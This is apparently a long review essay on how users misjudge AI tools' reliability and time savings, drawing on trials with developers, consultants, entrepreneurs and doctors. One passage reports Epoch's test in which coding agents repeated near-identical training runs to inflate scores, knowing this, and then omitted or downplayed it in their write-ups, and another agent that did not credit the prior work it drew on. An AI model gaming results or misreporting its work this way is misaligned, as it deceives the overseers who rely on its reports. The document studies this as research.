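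In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. About half saw mistakes that a person might make, and the rest saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike mistakes did. Participants could then choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the humanlike mistakes and 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on which link people chose.

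Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and because Dewey is a matching program, a strange mistake doesn't indicate incompetence as it would in a person. Strange mistakes may even do less harm than plausible ones. A parent sees at once that advice about baby food doesn't answer her question, but she could easily act on a plausible answer to a slightly different question. An office worker who abandons a tool over an absurd error, and keeps one whose errors look reasonable, may end up with more undetected errors.

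Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection, or judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, may be rational. A user could instead learn the tool's success rate separately for each kind of task, but that would take much longer, and in the meantime she might leave a good tool unused.

### Why a good average can mislead

Even users who don't project at all need to know where a tool fails, and they can't learn that from its average score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows mathematically that the average can also make a tool look safer than users will find it to be.

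In the model, every task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. At certain points, which Gans calls knowledge points, the AI has the right answer. For a task anywhere else, it estimates the answer from the nearest knowledge point on each side. Gans assumes that correct answers wander randomly along the line, so even neighbouring tasks can have rather different answers. For a task x between knowledge points a and b, the expected squared error, or variance, is:

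variance = (x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The variance is zero at a knowledge point and highest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a whole gap, it equals one-sixth of the gap's length. The user's payoff from relying on the AI is:

payoff = 1 − variance ÷ q

A user who doesn't rely on the AI gets a payoff of 0. The number q is the user's tolerance for error, which is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to spot. Relying on the AI is worthwhile when the variance is below q.

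Now suppose that gaps of length 2 alternate with gaps of length 8. The average gap is 5, but the long gaps take up 80% of the line, so a task picked at random falls in a long gap 80% of the time. The gap a user encounters therefore averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also affects bus passengers, who are more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than a short one.

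The difference between 5 and 6.8 can reverse a decision about whether to use the AI. If q is 1, an evaluation that counted every gap equally would give an average payoff of 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, so the AI would seem worth using. The user's real average payoff is 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13, so she would do better without it.

Gans derives a general rule for what he calls blind adoption, where the user must decide whether to rely on the AI without knowing which tasks fall in long gaps. Suppose knowledge points occur at random, with an average of λ per unit of line. The average gap is then 1/λ, and the average gap that a user encounters is twice that, 2/λ. One-sixth of 2/λ is 1/(3λ), so that is the average variance. The average payoff is 1 − 1/(3λq), and blind adoption is worthwhile only if:

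q ≥ 1 ÷ (3λ)

Whether an AI is worth having can depend on whether its user knows where the gaps are. In the example with gaps of 2 and 8, a user who knew this could use the AI only in the short gaps. She would gain 0.67 on a fifth of her tasks, or 0.13 per task overall, instead of losing 0.13.

Gans represents bigger and better-trained models as having more knowledge points. Doubling the density of these points shrinks the gaps between them from 2 and 8 to 1 and 4. With q at 1, the average payoff from blind adoption then rises from −0.13 to 0.43. But the long gaps are still four times as long as the short ones and still contain 80% of tasks, so a model can score better and still fail in ways that surprise users. If a user responds to the better model by giving it work that tolerates only half as much error, her average payoff falls back to −0.13.

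Gans's model contains no data. His warning about averages also depends on how evaluators choose their tasks. If they sampled tasks in the same proportions as users encounter them, the average would be accurate, though it still wouldn't show where the failures were. Users may also run into fewer failures than Gans assumes, since developers have good reason to train an AI tool most heavily on the tasks people request most. Gans spreads the knowledge points at random, without favoring any area, whereas real tools may have whole areas of weakness that persist as the tools improve.

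### How uneven current tools are

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, speed up AI research, and where their performance is still uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

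Overall, the agents improved quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks they completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

A researcher who knew only one of these figures could easily delegate the wrong work. In the invented task from the previous section, delegating and checking is faster than working by hand if the tool succeeds more than half the time. Suppose the times in that task also applied to monitoring and to serving code. Someone who assumed a 46% success rate for everything would do all the work by hand and lose about 17 minutes on each monitoring task. Someone who was impressed by the agents' monitoring and assumed 79% for everything would delegate all the work and lose 15 minutes on each piece of serving code.

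In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six AI models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of a marking scheme that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks that were ready to use, and a report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a good deal of work.

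In the same month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models were winning over 90% of runs of *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, at its basic level. Six months earlier, they had struggled to win at all. People who watched a new colleague master the game that quickly would probably trust that colleague with a chart, and human projection would lead them to trust the AI with one too.

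Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are a poor guide to performance at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. These problems mislead users in the same direction as Gans's inspection paradox, but don't depend on it.

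The 2026 figures from OpenAI and Epoch measure what the tools can do. Recent evidence about what users believe is scarcer. In Biswas and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a higher opinion of an AI on one task carried over to the next. That experiment is newer than the maths experiments, but it used a simulated AI and didn't test whether people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. It is therefore uncertain how strongly people project human difficulty onto the models they use now, although those models' abilities are clearly still uneven enough for projection to cause mistakes.

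### Misleading signals in the tool's own answers

Once a tool has answered, the user can at least read the answer and judge whether it seems right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can see how much probability it gave to the answer it chose. This internal confidence is often a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right, but chatbot users normally see only the text.

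In the experiments, 301 people read multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions, along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Knowing that confidence would have helped them, but these explanations didn't convey it.

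Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI tool's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. An employee who asks for a long justification may therefore trust the answer more with no better evidence that it is right.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to open with doubtful wording when the model's internal confidence was low and firm wording when it was high. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement matters most when people lose more by misjudging which answers to accept than by accepting too many, as with the law-school questions.

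The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all well behind current tools. The choice of questions also partly explains the size of the overestimate. To cover the full range of the models' internal confidence, the researchers included many questions on which that confidence was low, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The gap may well have been smaller on everyday questions. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, whereas an accountant reading an answer about accounting has other ways to judge it. The effect of length is harder to dismiss because it comes from how people read, though experts may be less prone to it.

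An agent that works alone for hours usually ends by writing an account of what it did, which may be the only thing a busy user reads. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method of training AI models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

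Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, which can look like a real improvement. Records of the agents' reasoning show that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

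The write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly false. The write-ups' omissions could still have misled a reader who checked each sentence, and Epoch's researchers had to check the results themselves. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but it didn't mention that method either.

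Inventing a training method is much harder than most office work, and these agents were reporting on attempts that had mostly failed. They may report more accurately on tasks they can do. But a user relies on the report most when the work has gone wrong, because reading it is the easiest way for her to find out.

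## Why users misjudge how much time AI saves

An employee can lose time by using AI even on a task it does well. To know whether the tool helped, she needs to compare how long the task took with how long it would have taken without AI, but she can measure only the first. Researchers can estimate the second by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI and comparing the average times.

### A trial with experienced programmers

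Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized controlled trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code.

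The developers listed real work they planned to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split into tasks of about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025. They reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

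They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The researchers wanted to know:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

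The developers expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 46 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought it had taken about 48 minutes, but it had taken about 71.

The simple ratio of average times gave an even larger slowdown, of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, using the equation:

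log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, so β measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to the 19% slowdown. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. The size of the slowdown is therefore quite uncertain, but it is much more certain that the developers misjudged the effect. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate afterwards was wrong by 22 percentage points.

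The developers misjudged the difference AI made, although they judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also reported their hours accurately. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on their reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings. But each developer completed only about 15 tasks of widely varying length, each done only once, so even one who kept careful notes could easily have missed the slowdown.

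### What slowed the developers down

The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they had known when it would help, they could have used it only then, and having access to it would not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five, including over-optimism about AI. Over-optimism would be a direct case of a wrong belief wasting time. Their evidence is the gap between estimates and results, which makes it plausible that optimism led to overuse but doesn't prove it.

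Knowing the code well also seems to have made AI less useful. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and several said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. One estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. The size of the projects added to the delays, because the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code and developers had to find and undo those changes. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which strange-looking lines had to stay because older software depended on them.

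The fifth supported cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and they often had to make major changes to the ones they accepted. They spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the result and did it himself.

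The evidence on ten other causes was mixed or missing. Some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible, but they weren't clearly slower than those who used it as normal. Inexperience with Cursor could also have played a part. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of practice was faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later said he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. Together, the two showed roughly no effect. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the last six causes, including an unfamiliar editor, abandoned tasks and the choice of statistical method. They warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about any single cause.

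The trial covered 16 people using early-2025 tools on mature code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might already save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could speed up even these developers on the same projects.

The outside experts were even further off than the developers. They knew the trial's design but had not tried the tools on these projects, so they may have relied on benchmark results, which would have raised their forecasts. According to METR's *Notes*, a later analysis found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of a well-known coding benchmark.

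### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with newer tools, including coding agents. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

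METR considers these figures unreliable, largely because of what the developers believed about AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

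If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has two groups of tasks that take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time for the first group by 10% and for the second by 60%, so it saves 35% overall. If she submits only tasks from the first group, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. But this reasoning depends on developers knowing, at least roughly, which tasks AI speeds up most, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether it sped them up on average. If they hold back tasks on which they wrongly expect AI to save a lot of time, the estimates could be only slightly too low.

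Even so, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews. Evidence from later in 2026 also suggests a greater speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup is for the whole company and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Still, the 19% slowdown is best read as a result about early-2025 tools. Whether people still overestimate the time AI saves, now that it probably saves some, is a separate question.

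Overestimating the time AI saves would also have different consequences today. A developer who believes AI cuts the time her work takes by 20%, when it adds 19%, uses it when she shouldn't. If she believes it saves 60% when it saves 30%, she is right to use it, and her mistake does no harm until it affects another decision. For example, she might promise a delivery date she can't meet, or use AI for a small fix she could make faster herself.

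Studies can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use the next one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

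That figure compares two models, so it doesn't give the gain over working without AI. It is also a measured gain, so it doesn't show how much faster the participants thought they were. A test of the perception gap with current models needs both the measured and the perceived gain over working without AI, for the same people.

### Small tasks and the cost of asking

People also overestimate the time AI saves on easy tasks that it can almost certainly do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 24 tasks that take less than five minutes by hand. Their three experiments had 2,691 participants in total, counting some people twice. Each easier task was paired with a harder one, such as adding 27 and 56 with adding seven numbers. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o.

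In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with help. A sample of 1,001 people, 307 of whom also made predictions, did the tasks either alone or with the chatbot, as chance decided. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one request per task. The average times in seconds were:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
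| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted the time for working alone about right, but they thought using the chatbot would take half as long as it did. The chatbot saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people were slower with AI (70.2 seconds) than alone (60.2 seconds). The chatbot saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and about 31 on adding seven numbers, but it added about 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make.

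Yu and colleagues divide the time spent on a task with AI into writing the request, waiting for the answer, and reading and using it. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, which is more than people had predicted for the whole task. Waiting for the answer, reading it and using it took another 37.6 seconds. Many participants already used the quickest way to ask, which was to copy the task instructions, and 41% of requests were written this way. Those tasks took 66.2 seconds, compared with 102.0 for the rest.

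People seem to overlook the time it takes to ask for help mainly when the helper is an AI. Some of the 600 participants predicted how long the tasks would take with help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected that help to save only about 11 seconds.

A better model probably wouldn't change these results much. GPT-4o could already name an Olympic medallist, and a more capable model wouldn't make users type faster. A tool that acts without a written request, such as a spelling checker that corrects words as the user types, could make more of a difference.

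The time people lose through this mistake is also much smaller than the mistake itself. They overestimated the saving by about 48 seconds, but using the chatbot for an easy task takes only ten seconds longer than working alone. Someone who does this twenty times a day would lose a little over three minutes. She may also give fewer wrong or poor answers, which Yu and colleagues excluded before comparing the times. These made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI.

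People seem to underestimate how often they use AI for easy tasks. In the first experiment, 498 people could use a chatbot whenever they liked, and they used it on 38% of the easier tasks. People asked to predict their use said they would use it on 20%. Almost none of them expected to ask an AI for another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those with the chatbot did. These were different groups, though, and a chatbot directly below the answer box is more tempting than one in a hypothetical question.

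Using AI didn't correct the belief either. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, then let them choose how to do two easier ones. People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. The group that started with the chatbot was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer.

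Yu and colleagues warn that using AI could strengthen the belief that it saves time, which could lead people to use it more. Habit could explain part of the result, because the researchers measured participants' choices immediately after the first two tasks. Participants also had little information for judging how much time AI saved, because the timer was hidden and nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

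### Faster work and more valuable work

In ordinary work, people choose their own tasks, and AI changes which ones they choose, so the question "How much faster does AI make you?" has several correct answers. METR (2026) explains this with a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a code change takes. If she still splits her day equally, she finishes four documents and eight code changes.

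With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Without AI, her new day's work would take twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. What her employer cares about is the gain in value, which usually lies between the two. METR's example measures value as:

value = √(documents × code changes)

By this measure, her value rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. The three answers differ more as AI gets better at part of the job. If a code change took five hours before AI and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value.

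The gap can be even larger for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them faster. Suppose a researcher spends two hours with AI on an interactive dashboard that would have taken her twenty hours by hand. She can truthfully say she worked ten times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only as much as one hour of her usual work, she has lost an hour.

The rule that the gain in value lies between the other two gains assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. METR points out that people divide their time according to the gains they perceive. A programmer who overrates AI's help with code may write too much code and too few documents, and so get less value from a tool that does speed her up.

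Rapid progress on one part of a job also translates into a smaller gain on the whole. METR (2026) uses this formula for a researcher who divides her time between coding and other work:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times more productive she becomes, β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster she now codes. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Suppose she used to spend half her time coding and now codes eight times as fast. If σ is 0, meaning each piece of code requires the same amount of other work, she becomes about 1.8 times as productive. If σ is 2, meaning code replaces other work fairly easily, she becomes 4.5 times as productive. Both gains are well below the eightfold speedup she would notice while coding. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software.

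Workers' own estimates show the same difference between speed and value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics, students and founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about value, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. The medians for these questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

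The value figures may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers Becker and colleagues studied were working more slowly with AI. The two results don't contradict each other, because most respondents did other kinds of work, but people's memories of how useful a tool was a year earlier are weak evidence.

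METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overestimate, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Nobody timed these employees' work, so their lower estimates could be more accurate than other people's or too low.

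### Explaining the gap

Surveys generally report larger gains from AI than experiments do, and firms' own estimates can exceed the measured results. Some of this difference may be real, because the surveys tend to be more recent and cover better tools. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, Becker and colleagues' trial, that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

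The choice of tasks can explain why people report more speed than value in a survey, but not the gap in the trial or in Yu and colleagues' second experiment, because the researchers fixed the tasks before anyone knew whether they would use AI. The developers could still have done more within each task when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, though that difference could be due to chance and longer code isn't always better. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

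Developers may not notice the time they spend waiting for the AI, which one said he spent on Twitter, but this could explain only a small part of their underestimate. In the recordings, waiting took up about 4% of the time on tasks with AI allowed. For a task that takes an hour by hand, that is about 3 of the 71 minutes it took with AI, while the developers' later estimate was about 23 minutes too low. Forgetting all the time they spent reviewing the AI's output would add only about 6 minutes. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people most clearly failed to allow for the time they spent writing the request, when they were busy typing rather than waiting.

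AI may also feel fast because it makes work easier. Yu and colleagues asked people to rate their effort on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.36 for people working alone and 1.74 for people with AI, about a quarter lower, but the time fell by only 8%. Someone who judged time by effort would overestimate the time saved. The developers in the trial disagreed about whether AI made their work easier, but 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards, and some may have been happy to work more slowly because it was more comfortable. If so, part of the lost time wasn't a loss to them, though it could be to an employer who pays by the hour.

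The effort explanation doesn't fit all the evidence either. The people who overestimated the saving in Yu and colleagues' second experiment were predicting it, and about half of them never did the timed tasks, so misremembering easy work as quick work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, using the chatbot strengthened people's belief that it was fast but didn't noticeably change their beliefs about effort. People seem to overestimate the saving before they use the chatbot, though the ease of using it may help the mistake persist.

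Today's agents have made it harder to define how long a task takes. Some developers in METR's follow-up study couldn't easily report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions, answers email for forty minutes while it works, and then spends fifteen minutes checking the result. The task took an hour from start to finish but only twenty minutes of her attention. Twenty minutes is the fairer figure if she had to answer the email anyway, but the fair figure is closer to an hour if she was only filling time until the agent finished.

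## When workers hand over tasks the tool does badly

Workers who misjudge how much time a tool saves mostly lose minutes, but those who misjudge whether it can do the task at all can end up with a wrong answer, often sooner than they would have reached the right one. The best-known evidence comes from consultants who used OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, when it was the most capable model available.

### A business case that misled GPT-4

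*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. All of them first did one task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training, which had videos and documents on how to use it well.

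About half of the consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests for this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how the figures should be read. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it was given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The researchers and BCG designed the task to have this result. They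 started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews, then revised and retested it until consultants would do it well and GPT-4 would do it badly without a lot of guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

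Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, so they weren't all copying its answer. But even in the untrained group, GPT-4 must have misled at least about 16% of those who would have been right alone (13.9 ÷ 84.5).

Consultants who used GPT-4 without the training finished about seven minutes sooner than those who worked without it, but were 14 percentage points less likely to be right. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing about 49 minutes of work (6.8 ÷ 0.139). Bad advice to a chief executive about which brand to back would normally do far more harm than that.

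The training slightly improved the quality of the work on the shoe, but it seems to have made results on the business case worse. The trained consultants were right 10.6 percentage points less often than the untrained ones, though that difference could be chance. The training taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, and it may have encouraged them to use it for more of the case, or to trust it more, without helping them see that the case was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

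Dell'Acqua and colleagues inferred over-reliance from these results but didn't measure the belief behind it. They asked the consultants beforehand how well they knew AI tools and how much of their work they thought AI could automate, and adjusting for the answers barely changed the effect. They didn't ask how likely the consultants thought GPT-4 was to get a case like this right. Some consultants may have doubted its answer and accepted it anyway to save effort.

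Laziness is a weaker explanation here than it would be in many offices, because the consultants had incentives to do well. The best 20% of performers were mentioned to their supervisors, which could affect bonuses and promotion, and the worst 5% lost a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus. BCG also doesn't reward staff for finishing early. Still, consultants with GPT-4 handed in the case sooner, which fits both misplaced trust and wanting to finish quickly.

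The 19-point difference also comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed it. It shows how much harm one bad delegation can do, but not how often consultants delegate badly. A current model might well read the interviews correctly, but workers could still make the same mistake with many other tasks, such as the serving code that OpenAI's agents usually failed to write in 2026.

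### Business owners who followed the wrong advice

When an employee accepts a bad answer from an AI tool, someone else often bears the loss. Small business owners bear it themselves, so weak incentives are a less likely explanation when AI advice hurts them.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment that randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI business adviser running on GPT-4. The published version reports that the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits on average. But it lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start, and may have raised it by more than 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well.

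Otis and colleagues trace the difference between weaker and stronger owners to which suggestions they selected and how they carried them out. The weaker owners didn't ask worse questions or get worse advice. Suppose the adviser tells two shopkeepers to cut prices, advertise and stock a new product. One knows her margins are too thin for a price cut and only advertises. The other cuts prices and loses money on every sale. Both may have the same overall opinion of the adviser, but the second loses money because she can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. This is the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues found in the law-school experiment.

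A struggling owner may pick a good suggestion but lack the money or staff to carry it out properly, so poor judgment isn't the only possible reason. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is also stronger than the evidence for a gain or loss within either one. The number of owners behind the finding is unclear, because a later account by the HBS AI Institute mentions "over 300" instead of 640. The owners' beliefs about the adviser are again inferred from what they did.

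### Doctors given wrong answers

Researchers can test whether experts notice an AI's mistakes by planting some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

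Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the three altered cases accounted for all of that difference, the gap on those cases averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

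The 14 points are the difference between good and bad advice from ChatGPT, not between using AI and working without it, because the trial had no group without AI. Anyone who uses good advice will do worse when someone secretly corrupts it. The doctors could have avoided the loss by ignoring ChatGPT, but they would then have given up whatever they gained from it on the other cases. The trial also doesn't show that the course failed, since every doctor had taken it. With about 12 minutes per case, some doctors may have lacked the time to check the advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI weren't enough to stop its errors from affecting the doctors' work.

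How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. Even rather careless trust does little damage when a tool is as accurate as the specialised one tested in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), whose displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings (0.6%), pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

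In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected 29 errors and created 38, so the experts would have done slightly better to keep their first answers. Time pressure didn't change how often the AI led them into an error, which stayed at about 7%, but it made their errors larger. These are simple counts with no statistical test. They suggest that people can over-rely on AI without time pressure, though time pressure can make the resulting errors larger.

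*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong answers experts accept from AI. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. In this part of the study, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best.

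CORA helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, 37 of the 46 physicians improved, and only one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Their judgment of the citations had a lot to do with both:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
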